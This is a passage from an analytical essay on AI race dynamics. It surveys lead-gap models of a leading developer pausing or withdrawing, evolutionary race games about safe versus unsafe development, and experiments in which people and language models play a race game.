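| 5% to research, 25% to safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% to research, 25% to safety throughout | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
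| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

The ceiling and the rule on older models do badly because they slow the leader late, when its systems are already very capable. The follower can then copy most of what the leader has learned and catch up at a high level of capability while knowing much less about safety. If the leader pauses early, the follower has less to copy. Fixed shares for research and safety spread the delay over the whole period, but if the research share is very low, the follower's systems become the main danger even though the leader stays ahead.

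Gan fixes the follower's safety learning at half the leader's full-speed rate, whatever the leader does, so the follower doesn't become more reckless in any of these cases. The results therefore show what happens when a less careful developer catches up or takes over, but not whether the leader's restraint changes how careful that developer is.

The follower's fixed rate of learning strongly affects the results. If the follower learned as fast as the leader does at full speed, a 12-month pause would leave a risk of 62% instead of 94% when both states have to finish. If it kept its slower rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. Without the pause, neither change would bring the risk below 94%. A leader's safety research thus reduces risk much more if it reaches the follower and both have time to use it.

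### Getting the follower to pause

In a separate game, Gan lets the follower choose between pausing and advancing, but not how much care to take. In the illustrative payoffs, each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. The follower therefore does better by advancing whatever the leader does, so it won't pause just because the leader does. This result follows from the assumed payoffs and is not evidence about how states would behave.

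Inspections can change the follower's choice. If inspectors catch a state's secret advance early enough, the other state restarts and both get the race payoff of 1. A state that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, while keeping the agreement yields 2.5. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the expected payoff from cheating to about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2).

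The "clock" in the paper's title comes from the growth of computing power during the pause. At the start, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of mutual pausing it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. So inspectors have to work faster and cost more, until the agreement is no longer worth the expense. In the main example, this happens after about 19 months. If both states also commit to the same safety research, the agreement becomes more valuable and can last more than 25 months.

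As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, none of this deters the follower if the leader has withdrawn for good.

### If the leader never resumes

The following figures come from applying Gan's equations to a leader that stops permanently at the start of the takeoff period, shuts down its general systems and keeps only narrow ones. Gan doesn't report results for a permanent stop.

The follower reaches the leader's old level after 12 months, as it does during a pause. After that, it has nobody to copy and advances only through its own research. It reaches the final milestone after about 48 months. The risk of catastrophe is 62%, compared with 80% in a race and 29% with a temporary pause.

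The permanent stop is safer than the race partly because only one state can cause a catastrophe. The follower also has more time to learn about safety. It learns at half the leader's rate, so in 48 months it learns as much as the leader would in 24, while a racing leader finishes after 18 months.

Whether a permanent stop is better than a pause depends on what happens after the first state finishes. If that ends all danger, the leader should resume after the pause and win. If each state remains dangerous until it finishes, the risk is 94% with a pause and still 62% with a permanent stop. A leader that resumes makes new discoveries that the follower can copy, so the follower reaches the most dangerous levels sooner and with less safety knowledge.

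How quickly the follower learns about safety matters even more after the leader stops permanently, because the leader's safety work then protects people only if the follower adopts it.

| Follower's safety learning, compared with the leader's full-speed rate | Risk after a permanent stop |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 92% |
| One half (Gan's assumption) | 62% |
| The same | 14% |

The result of the leader's withdrawal depends more on how much care the follower then takes than on how quickly it catches up, but the model doesn't specify how the follower's care would change. The withdrawal could be a great success if the follower took more care once the pressure eased, or worse than the original race if it took less. Even if the leader's departure ended diffusion immediately, the follower would take 20 months instead of 12 to reach the leader's old level but would finish only about a month later,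 because by then most of its progress comes from its own growing computing power.

The calculation includes only one follower. With several followers, the new leader's discoveries would help those behind it, and the race could continue as before at a lower level of capability.

### What a single lab can promise

A leader could try to limit both risk and delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a lab that promises to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late. The paper represents the rival only through this deadline.

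The lab can keep both promises by putting all its computing power into safety research for a year, then following its original development path. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety research.

Whether this works depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the main scenario assumes, no plan can meet both promises. Learning first can meet both if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the lab's risk falls from 75% to 8%, and its customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years.

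The 8% excludes the follower's accidents and depends on the lab learning early. The ceiling that did badly in the table above instead let the leader run ahead and slowed it only when danger was high. Two labs could keep the same promise about their own risk in these two ways and have very different followers.

### How much followers really copy

The 81% is an estimate that depends on the AI Futures Project's judgments of the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. With the same catch-up time, Gan's simpler formula gives a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

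The measured lag depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps of four to 14 months. Seven months would imply a diffusion share of about 70%. Models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily.

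The catch-up time is harder to check because no leader at the frontier has halted and let others catch up. A follower could stay a steady distance behind by copying the leader or by doing its own research at the leader's pace, so we can't infer the catch-up time from a steady lag.

Companies in China do copy. Anthropic argues that they have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and by large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in stricter controls. Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a US House committee in April 2026, called the distillation campaigns serious but said they don't fully explain the companies' progress, which also includes genuine innovations.

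Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference. Published ideas spread quickly. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Distillation may also make training several times more efficient, although Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and doubts that distillation can close a tenfold gap. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the Chinese companies it examines, still devote much more computing power to experiments than to final training runs, which suggests that they cannot copy most of what they use.

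Other work also suggests that copying has limits. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released up to March 2025. Computing power explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period, while the computing power used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found lasting differences in efficiency between companies, so some know-how doesn't spread. But they didn't trace where each company got its ideas, and their results don't translate directly into a diffusion share. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that many improvements in methods help mainly at large scale, in which case a follower with few chips gains less from copying them.

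Together, these points make 81% look high. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. If the follower instead had a tenth of the leader's computing power and used it equally well, diffusion would account for about 55% of its initial progress in the model, and the catch-up time would be just under nine months. If the leader stopped permanently, the follower would finish after about 35 months instead of 48. That would leave it less time to learn about safety, so the risk would be about 78% instead of 62%.

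The model may also underestimate how long a follower would take to catch up with a halted leader, because its diffusion closes the gap even if the follower lacks the chips to use what it copies. If computing power matters as much as Mertens and colleagues find, a follower short of chips might take longer than a year.

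## Models in which developers imitate one another

Followers can copy how carefully a leader works as well as what it discovers. Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through this kind of imitation. In a typical simulation, many players compete, each with a fixed strategy. Occasionally, one player compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy, which is more likely if the other earned more. Players also sometimes try a strategy at random. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) explains that this approach doesn't require every player to work out a Nash equilibrium. Followers in such a model become more careful if careful developers do well, whether or not the followers understand why.

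### The race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the race game that later papers in this line use. Two developers race through W development steps and play either safe or unsafe at each one. Playing safe costs c per step, while playing unsafe costs nothing and is s times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers that finish together share it. Each step also brings in sales worth b, which the developers divide according to their speed. If a developer plays unsafe, others find out with probability p_fo, in which case it sells nothing at that step. A developer that always plays unsafe also has a probability p_r, the setback risk, of losing everything it has earned.

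Each developer has one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying what its rival did at the previous step.

These models measure corner-cutting directly, as unsafe play. A developer that always plays safe stays in the race but moves more slowly, so its restraint is a slowdown. But all developers start level, so none is a leader in the sense of having a head start.

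This example uses the paper's values: a prize of 10,000 over 100 steps, sales of 4 and a safety cost of 1 per step, a speed advantage of 1.5, a 50% chance of being found out and a 60% risk of a setback. The prize is worth 100 per step at the safe pace. Two safe developers each get half of that, plus 2 in sales minus the safety cost of 1, for a payoff of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 per step to it. It also earns 1.2 in sales, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping the total, so its average payoff is 60.5. The table gives a developer's average payoff per step.

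| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 1.8 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each gets a higher payoff from unsafe play whether its rival is safe or unsafe. If one unsafe developer appears in a large population of safe ones, a safe developer that compares itself with the newcomer has a 72% chance of switching to unsafe play under the paper's copying rule. The newcomer has a 28% chance of switching to safe play when it compares itself with a safe developer. Unsafe play therefore tends to spread until every developer's payoff has fallen from 51 to 30.6.

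### When safe play spreads

If the prize is large compared with sales, two thresholds describe the outcome. When everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive s times as fast, but developers keep them only with probability 1 − p_r. Developers as a group therefore do better if all are safe when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe play spreads depends on which strategy earns more when half of the rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer gets half a prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets a whole prize from a safe rival and half a prize from an unsafe one, s times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. Safe play comes out ahead when

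p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, this gives three regions.

| Setback risk | Better for developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Unsafe play |
| 33% to 78% | Safe play | Unsafe play |
| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play |

Han and colleagues argue that regulators should promote safety only in the middle region, because below 33%, speed raises social welfare. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. In an extension where a setback also takes some or all of the safe rival's earnings, the thresholds stay the same in a short race, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose.

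Being found out makes little difference in a short race either. Even if it happened at every step, the unsafe developer in the example would still earn 60 against a safe rival, because it would lose only its sales. *Trust or Check?* (2026) gives customers a larger role by letting them decide whether to keep checking a developer, which takes effort. In the long run, customers either reject unsafe systems, widely adopt unsafe systems or widely adopt safe ones. Restraint is therefore more likely to be profitable, and to spread, if customers can easily tell which developers are careful.

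The results change if the race is so long that sales matter more than the prize. Safe play then spreads more easily, sometimes even when developers would earn more if all were unsafe. A leader's withdrawal might lengthen the race for the remaining developers, but in the example safe play takes over only in races longer than about 2,300 steps. The withdrawal would have to make a 100-step race more than 20 times as long.

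### One developer fewer

Han and colleagues also let more than two developers race at once. With N developers in a short race, safe play spreads if

p_r > 1 − 1/(s × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

The table applies this formula to a speed advantage of 1.5.

| Developers in each race | Safe play spreads if the setback risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 94% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 33% |

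A larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer, which then wins. Safe play therefore becomes easier to sustain when a competitor leaves, but the difference is small until only one or two developers remain. Because the developers are identical, the formula can't be used to tell whether the leader's departure has a different effect from any other developer's.

### Followers who answer in kind

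A conditionally safe follower responds to the leader's actions rather than to earnings. If the leader always plays safe, the follower does too, and each earns 51 in the example. If the leader plays unsafe, the follower switches one step later but never catches up. The leader then earns about 60.6, so it does better by racing unless the setback risk is above about 66%. This is why adding conditional developers doesn't change the thresholds in a short race.

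Conditionally safe developers matter more in a very long race. If nobody ever finds out about unsafe play, always-safe developers outcompete unsafe ones only when the setback risk is above 64%, while conditionally safe developers do so above 25%. The 25% figure is probably too low, because the paper's formulas don't apply the setback risk to a conditionally safe developer that has switched to unsafe play. If they did, the threshold would be 50%.

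With more than two developers, the conditional strategy is to play safe only if everyone did so at the previous step. A leader that plays safe from the start therefore keeps conditional followers playing safe as long as nobody else cuts corners. Restraint that begins later may fail, because once two or more conditional followers have switched to unsafe play, each continues in response to the others even if the leader slows down. The same would be true if the leader withdrew, although the paper doesn't model this.

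*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) adds a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The model fitted to a laboratory test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also adds it. The new strategy is the most common one at a setback risk of 60%. A follower using this strategy would play safe from the second step on if the leader showed restraint.

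### A few developers with many ties

In the basic game, every developer is equally likely to meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, instead placed developers on a network, where each one races against and copies only those it has ties to. This model comes closest to representing a prominent developer's restraint, because some developers have far more ties than others.

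Their unequal networks have 1,000 developers with an average of four ties each. In one type, newcomers tend to connect to developers that already have many ties. In the other, each newcomer connects to both ends of an existing tie, which creates many groups of three developers that are all connected to one another. Every developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and its success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. The researchers ran 25 simulations on each of ten networks of each type.

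Unsafe play became less common across most of the region where safety is better for developers but doesn't normally spread. The improvement was larger in networks with many groups of three. A grid on which everyone has four neighbours made almost no difference, so the effect comes from inequality between developers rather than simply from having a network.

Well-connected developers, or hubs, favour safety, probably because being unsafe earns them less than being safe once their neighbours copy them. At a setback risk of 50%, the value used in the experiments with fixed safe developers, an unsafe hub with 50 safe neighbours earns 3,780 per step, but its earnings fall to about 1,910 after the neighbours copy it. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 2,550.

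Cimpeanu and colleagues then made up to 10% of developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the short race at a 50% risk, safety rose sharply as they converted the hubs, rose less as they converted moderately connected developers, and then levelled off. When they converted the same 10% in reverse order, the sharp early rise disappeared.

In a race of a million steps, making only the largest hub safe, 0.1% of the population, led everyone to play safe in most simulations. But at both setback risks tested, 10% and 30%, a safe developer already earns more than an unsafe one against either kind of rival, so the hub speeds up a change that the payoffs already favour. In the short race, unsafe play earns more in every pairing, and a single safe hub is not enough to make everyone play safe.

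### Would followers copy a restrained leader?

A hub that never changes its strategy must still earn enough for its neighbours to copy it. In the short race at a 50% risk, a safe hub with 50 ties earns 90 if all its neighbours are unsafe. A neighbour with three other ties, all to unsafe developers, earns about 190 and has no reason to copy the hub. If three of the hub's neighbours are safe, the hub earns about 238, and the unsafe neighbour will almost certainly copy it if it compares their earnings. A restrained leader therefore needs a few safe neighbours before others will copy it.

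This works because the hub takes part in 50 races, each with its own prize. The hub with three safe neighbours earns less than 5 per race, while its unsafe neighbour earns about 48. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of ties, the benefit of unequal networks almost vanished. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* reports a similar limit for other games, in which unequal networks promote cooperation when players give up little to take part.

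A race to general AI has one prize and a handful of leading developers who all compete with one another, so it looks more like the basic game than this network. In the basic game, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried giving safe hubs so much extra money that their neighbours would always copy them, but this improved safety only slightly. Fame and funding may therefore not be enough for a restrained leader to change the whole field.

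In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers in the same race game can publicly commit to safe play. An overview by the same group, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), calls for work on how such commitments would operate on networks. Such a model would be the closest match for a prominent developer that announces its restraint.

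None of these papers models a leader that withdraws. A permanently safe hub still races and can share prizes, but a leader that keeps only narrow AI has given up the prize. If followers judge the leader by its earnings, they would imitate it only if its narrow products earned more than racing does. This is impossible in the short-race example, where unsafe developers earn 30.6 per step and all sales are worth only 4. In a very long race, safe developers earn about 1 per step, so a narrow business with more than a quarter of those sales could attract imitators. Withdrawal is therefore least likely to spread when the prize seems close.

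Followers may also stop comparing themselves with a company that has left the race. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) divides players into developers, users, regulators and media commentators, and each player copies only members of its own group. If followers put a maker of narrow tools in a different group from themselves, its success would not influence them. A hub's departure would then remove an example of careful work if the hub was safe, or of corner-cutting if it was unsafe.

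### Do people copy what pays?

Cimpeanu and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in support of their copying rule, but Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) found evidence against it in *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma*. More than 600 people played on either a grid or a network in which some people had more neighbours than others. They responded to what their neighbours did and ignored their neighbours' earnings. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016). The shape of the network again made no difference in a model built from people's observed behaviour, described in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). These results don't rule out imitation among developers, because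 companies may watch their rivals' profits more closely than people in an experiment watch their neighbours' points.

If followers respond to what other developers do, restraint could spread even when it doesn't benefit them. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with groups of 24 players who chose how much to give to a common pool. Each player had five neighbours. In each group, four players were secretly controlled by a computer and always gave the maximum. People next to one such player gave more than they otherwise would, but the effect didn't reach their neighbours' neighbours. People next to two of them gave less than people next to one, which suggests that too much generosity invites free riding. The limited reach matters less for AI, because the leading developers all watch one another directly. Free riding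 is a more serious concern, since a follower that sees several careful rivals may decide that it doesn't need to be careful itself.

Prominent players can also influence others without serving as an example. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 24 people propose how to divide 100 points and another 24 accept or refuse. When the six who insisted most on fairness had the most ties, the average offer rose to 47.9 points, the highest in the main comparison. Proposers offered more because these players kept refusing low offers, not because they copied them. A leader that stops at narrow AI would have similar leverage only if its rivals still needed something it could refuse to supply, such as chips or data.

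## Experiments with people and language models

In the experiments on imitation, people shared money or chose whether to cooperate, but they didn't race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of the evolutionary race game for real money. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, whose chief executive argues against racing to general AI.

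### The race

Players competed online in pairs, each running a company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players couldn't know in advance which round would be the last. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

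The companies also earned a small number of points each round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe company got 2.4 points and the Safe one got 0.6.

Only a company that won or tied risked a setback, which would cost it everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. A losing company kept its round payments no matter how it had played.

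Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the danger was capped at 90% than when it was capped at 60%, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to be related to how they raced. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble didn't predict their play. The researchers later added the 10% cap, which raised Unsafe play to 64%, only eight percentage points more than under the 90% cap.

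### How players responded to their rivals

The results most relevant to restraint come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. They used 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards to estimate what made an Unsafe choice more likely.

The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was the rival's previous move. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.83 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

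That figure applies to players who had just played Safe themselves and were about level with their rival. For those who had just played Unsafe, the estimated odds ratio is 2.7, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

The effect of position depends on the player's own last move, so it is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The table gives the effect of being one step further ahead, calculated from the same coefficients.

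| Player's last move | Rival's last move | One more step ahead multiplies the odds of Unsafe by |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.92 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.23 |

After both players had played Safe, a player was less likely to switch to Unsafe when ahead and more likely to when behind. The coefficient was −0.296, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Excluding each player's first move changed the coefficient to −0.238 and the p-value to 0.113, so the result depends on how the data are analyzed.

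Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. One likely reason is that Unsafe moves create leads, so players who favour them tend to get ahead. A simpler analysis that estimated one effect of position for all players also linked being ahead to slightly more Unsafe play, but that effect was not significant either.

There is better evidence that players respond to their rivals' moves, but the size of that response is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. There, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.28 (odds ratio 1.3, p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than responses to the latest move.

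### What this suggests about restraint

Here, as in the evolutionary race game, a leader shows restraint by slowing down. By the fullest estimates, when a follower is one step behind and has just played Safe, its odds of choosing Unsafe are about a third lower if the leader has also just played Safe than if the leader has played Unsafe. If the leader has played Safe and the follower is also level with it, the odds are about half what they are for a follower one step behind a leader that has played Unsafe. Both estimates support the view that a leader who slows down reduces the pressure on its rivals.

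A follower can't close the gap on a Safe leader by playing Safe, because both then move at the same speed. It has to play Unsafe, which gains it half a step each time. If the leader paused or withdrew, a follower could catch up without cutting corners, but no player in the experiment could stand still.

The game's payoffs may also explain some of the matching. The table shows average earnings under a 60% cap, calculated from the paper's formulas, for companies that never change their choice.

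| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company always Safe** | 59 | 5 |
| **Company always Unsafe** | 49 | 27 |

Each company does best by matching its rival, so their choices are strategic complements. But with a cap of 10%, always playing Unsafe earns more against either rival. The tendency to match might be weaker in a race with different rewards.

A company that commits to Safe play is also easy to beat. If the two start level, a rival that chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on will finish half a step ahead. Over nine rounds with a cap of 60%, the rival's setback risk is less than 7%. It needs to cut only enough corners to stay just ahead, as in the slowdown version of the lead-gap model. This is why a strategy of playing Safe whatever the rival does is never part of a Nash equilibrium when companies can also choose strategies that copy the rival's last move.

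To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han fitted the four-strategy version of the evolutionary model. If players strongly favour strategies that earn more, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% under the three caps, far from what people did. They got a good fit only by making earnings matter very little. In the fitted version, a player comparing two strategies picks one that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fit shows that copying strategies are compatible with the data, but it gives little support to the idea that people imitate whatever earns more.

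Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about a leader that stops. It had only two players, so a leader's withdrawal would leave the follower with no rival, and the experiment can't show whether a follower would start racing the company behind it. A setback harmed only the company that had it, whereas in most of the race models a follower's accident can destroy everyone. Players also reached their positions through their own choices, so the estimates don't isolate how being behind affects a person.

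### Language models as players

In August 2026, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The main comparison covers 340 people and seven models, with 60 records of play for each model.

To find out what each group responded to, the researchers trained a program to predict the next choice from five facts: both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the risk cap and the round number. They measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The table shows how often each group chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which fact contributed most.

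| Player | Unsafe choices | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between players (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk cap, in effect |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap between players (33%) |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Risk cap for two, rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move contributed only 7% to predictions of its choices. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. Its rival's moves also seemed to predict its choices, but only because the rival was a copy following the same rule. A leader's slowdown would probably have little effect on a follower that plays like this.

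People's play also varied much more than the Claude models' play. When the researchers sorted all the records into eleven common patterns, people's records fell into all eleven, while at least 93% of each Claude model's records fell into two.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two small OpenAI models. These larger races allow a comparison by rank, which a two-player race can't. The last row shows results for GPT-5-nano with a prompt that described the company's executive as a risk-taker.

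| | First or tied for first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-taking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |

GPT-5-nano was more careful when ahead than when behind, but adding the description reversed this. The researchers suspect the same problem as in the human data, since companies that play Unsafe more often are more likely to be ahead. They would need to assign positions at random to separate the effect of rank from the effect of the habits that led to it.

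The number of rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. In the evolutionary model, by contrast, safe play becomes harder to sustain with each added competitor. A larger group also divides the same round income among more companies and gives each language model a longer prompt, which confounds the comparison. All of these races kept the same number of companies throughout, so they don't show what happens when one leaves.

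It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. The researchers tested an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the instructions to describe the executive as very bold instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they raced.

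Models differ just as much in single decisions with high stakes. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 490 scenarios in which each side gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the option with the greatest combined benefit 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. Because models differ this much, their choices can't stand in for those of people who run companies or governments.

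### Do people who are behind give up or gamble?

A player who is behind can put in less effort or take bigger risks. Earlier experiments separate these two responses, which the race game combines. The patent-race theory that a small lead discourages the follower is about effort, and experiments only partly support it.

In the experiment *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, which predicts that the leader invests more than the follower. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also didn't become a monopoly as the gap widened, which would have happened if followers had given up.

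Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a version of the model by Fudenberg and colleagues in which a small lead can end the race. Ninety-four people played 470 races in pairs. In each round they invested 0, 1 or 2 points in research, and the first to collect 16 points won the prize. If both invested, each gained an extra point from the other's work. In theory, tied players should invest 2. Once one player leads by at least two points, the leader should drop to 1 and the other should quit.

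Players who were level invested about 1.7 on average, leaders 1.5 and followers between 0.8 and 1.0. This order matches the prediction, but followers kept investing. The comparison with the theory isn't exact, because the averages include followers who were only one point behind, and the theory predicts that they invest some of the time. Players who started behind rarely won, while those who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so many followers paid for research that was unlikely to win them the prize.

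This weakens the worry that a leader's withdrawal could bring back followers who had given up as completely as the theory predicts. Followers who never stopped competing have less effort to resume, though they could still increase it.

Kassab and Xie also found that followers invested about one point more, on a scale from 0 to 2, after a round in which they had learned from the leader. This large effect suggests that a leader who stops making discoveries would discourage followers as well as slow them down. But followers could learn only in rounds when they invested, so the estimate probably also reflects differences in how steadily people invest.

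*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) tested how followers respond when the rewards of catching up change, which neither experiment above shows. It involved 86 people and assigned starting positions at random. A player one step ahead earned 200 points a round, and a player behind earned nothing. Level players each earned 100 points or, under full competition, nothing. Players could pay to raise their chance of moving up a step.

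Full competition made tied players invest more, because only a lead earned anything. They chose a chance of success about ten percentage points higher when they expected a long game and six points higher when they expected a short one. Followers invested less, because catching up would bring them only a tie, which earned nothing. Their investment fell more in the short game, where they had little time to turn a tie into a lead.

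A leader's withdrawal would instead raise the follower's reward for reaching the leader's old position, because the follower would face no rival there. On this evidence, the follower should invest more. But if another follower were close behind, the two would be like the level players, who invested most when competition was fiercest.

None of these three experiments let players cut corners. Tournament experiments come closer because they let people choose how much risk to take. In their review of this research, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the reward. A safe choice leaves the ranking unchanged, so a player who is behind has to take a risk to win.

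In *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010), two players simultaneously chose between a safe and a risky strategy. Their risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether their gambles tended to succeed or fail together, and most people played roughly as the theory predicted. A gamble helps a follower only if its result differs from the leader's. If both gambles always turn out the same way, the leader can protect its lead by gambling too. Two AI developers that take the same shortcut may also succeed or fail together, so a follower has a better chance of getting ahead if it tries a different one.

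These findings are consistent if choosing speed had different consequences in each experiment. In the patent races, players paid money for speed, and those who were behind spent less. In the race game by Fernández Domingos and Han, Unsafe development was faster and also paid more in every round, so a discouraged player had no reason to stop choosing it. A real follower can spend less on research while taking more risk with what it builds. If the leader withdrew, the follower could then spend more and take less risk, though how much less would depend on who was next in line.

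### An experiment in which the leader leaves

A direct test would need at least three players and a leader that leaves partway through. Researchers could adapt the race game for this by assigning head starts at random, so that being ahead was not a result of playing Unsafe. After the fourth round, the leader would withdraw for good in some races, pause for three rounds and return in others, and in the rest slow down by being limited to Safe moves.

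The experiment would also need two comparison groups. In one, all three companies would stay, to show how play changes over time without a departure. In the other, the company in last place would leave, to separate the effect of losing the leader from the effect of having one fewer competitor. The experimenters should tell all participants at the start that any company might leave, since otherwise the groups could play differently even before the departure.

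The head starts should also vary. If the companies begin at 3, 2 and 0 steps, the second company is well ahead of its only remaining rival once the leader has gone. If they begin at 3, 1 and 0.5, the remaining two are almost level. The lead-gap model predicts that the second company will take more care when it is well ahead, but may cut more corners when the two are almost level.

The rules would have to let players choose their spending on speed separately from their level of safety, so that a follower could speed up without becoming less safe. A setback would also have to cost every player money, including those who have left, because a leader that withdraws is still exposed to its followers' accidents.

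The experiment would need about 90 races, or 270 people, per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the share of Unsafe choices among second-placed players. This assumes that the share varies between people as much as it did in the two-player races, where the standard deviation was about 24 percentage points. More people would be needed if only a few rounds remained after the departure, because shares based on few choices vary more. Having a computer play the leader would reduce the number of participants by a third, but people might respond differently to a rival they knew was a machine.

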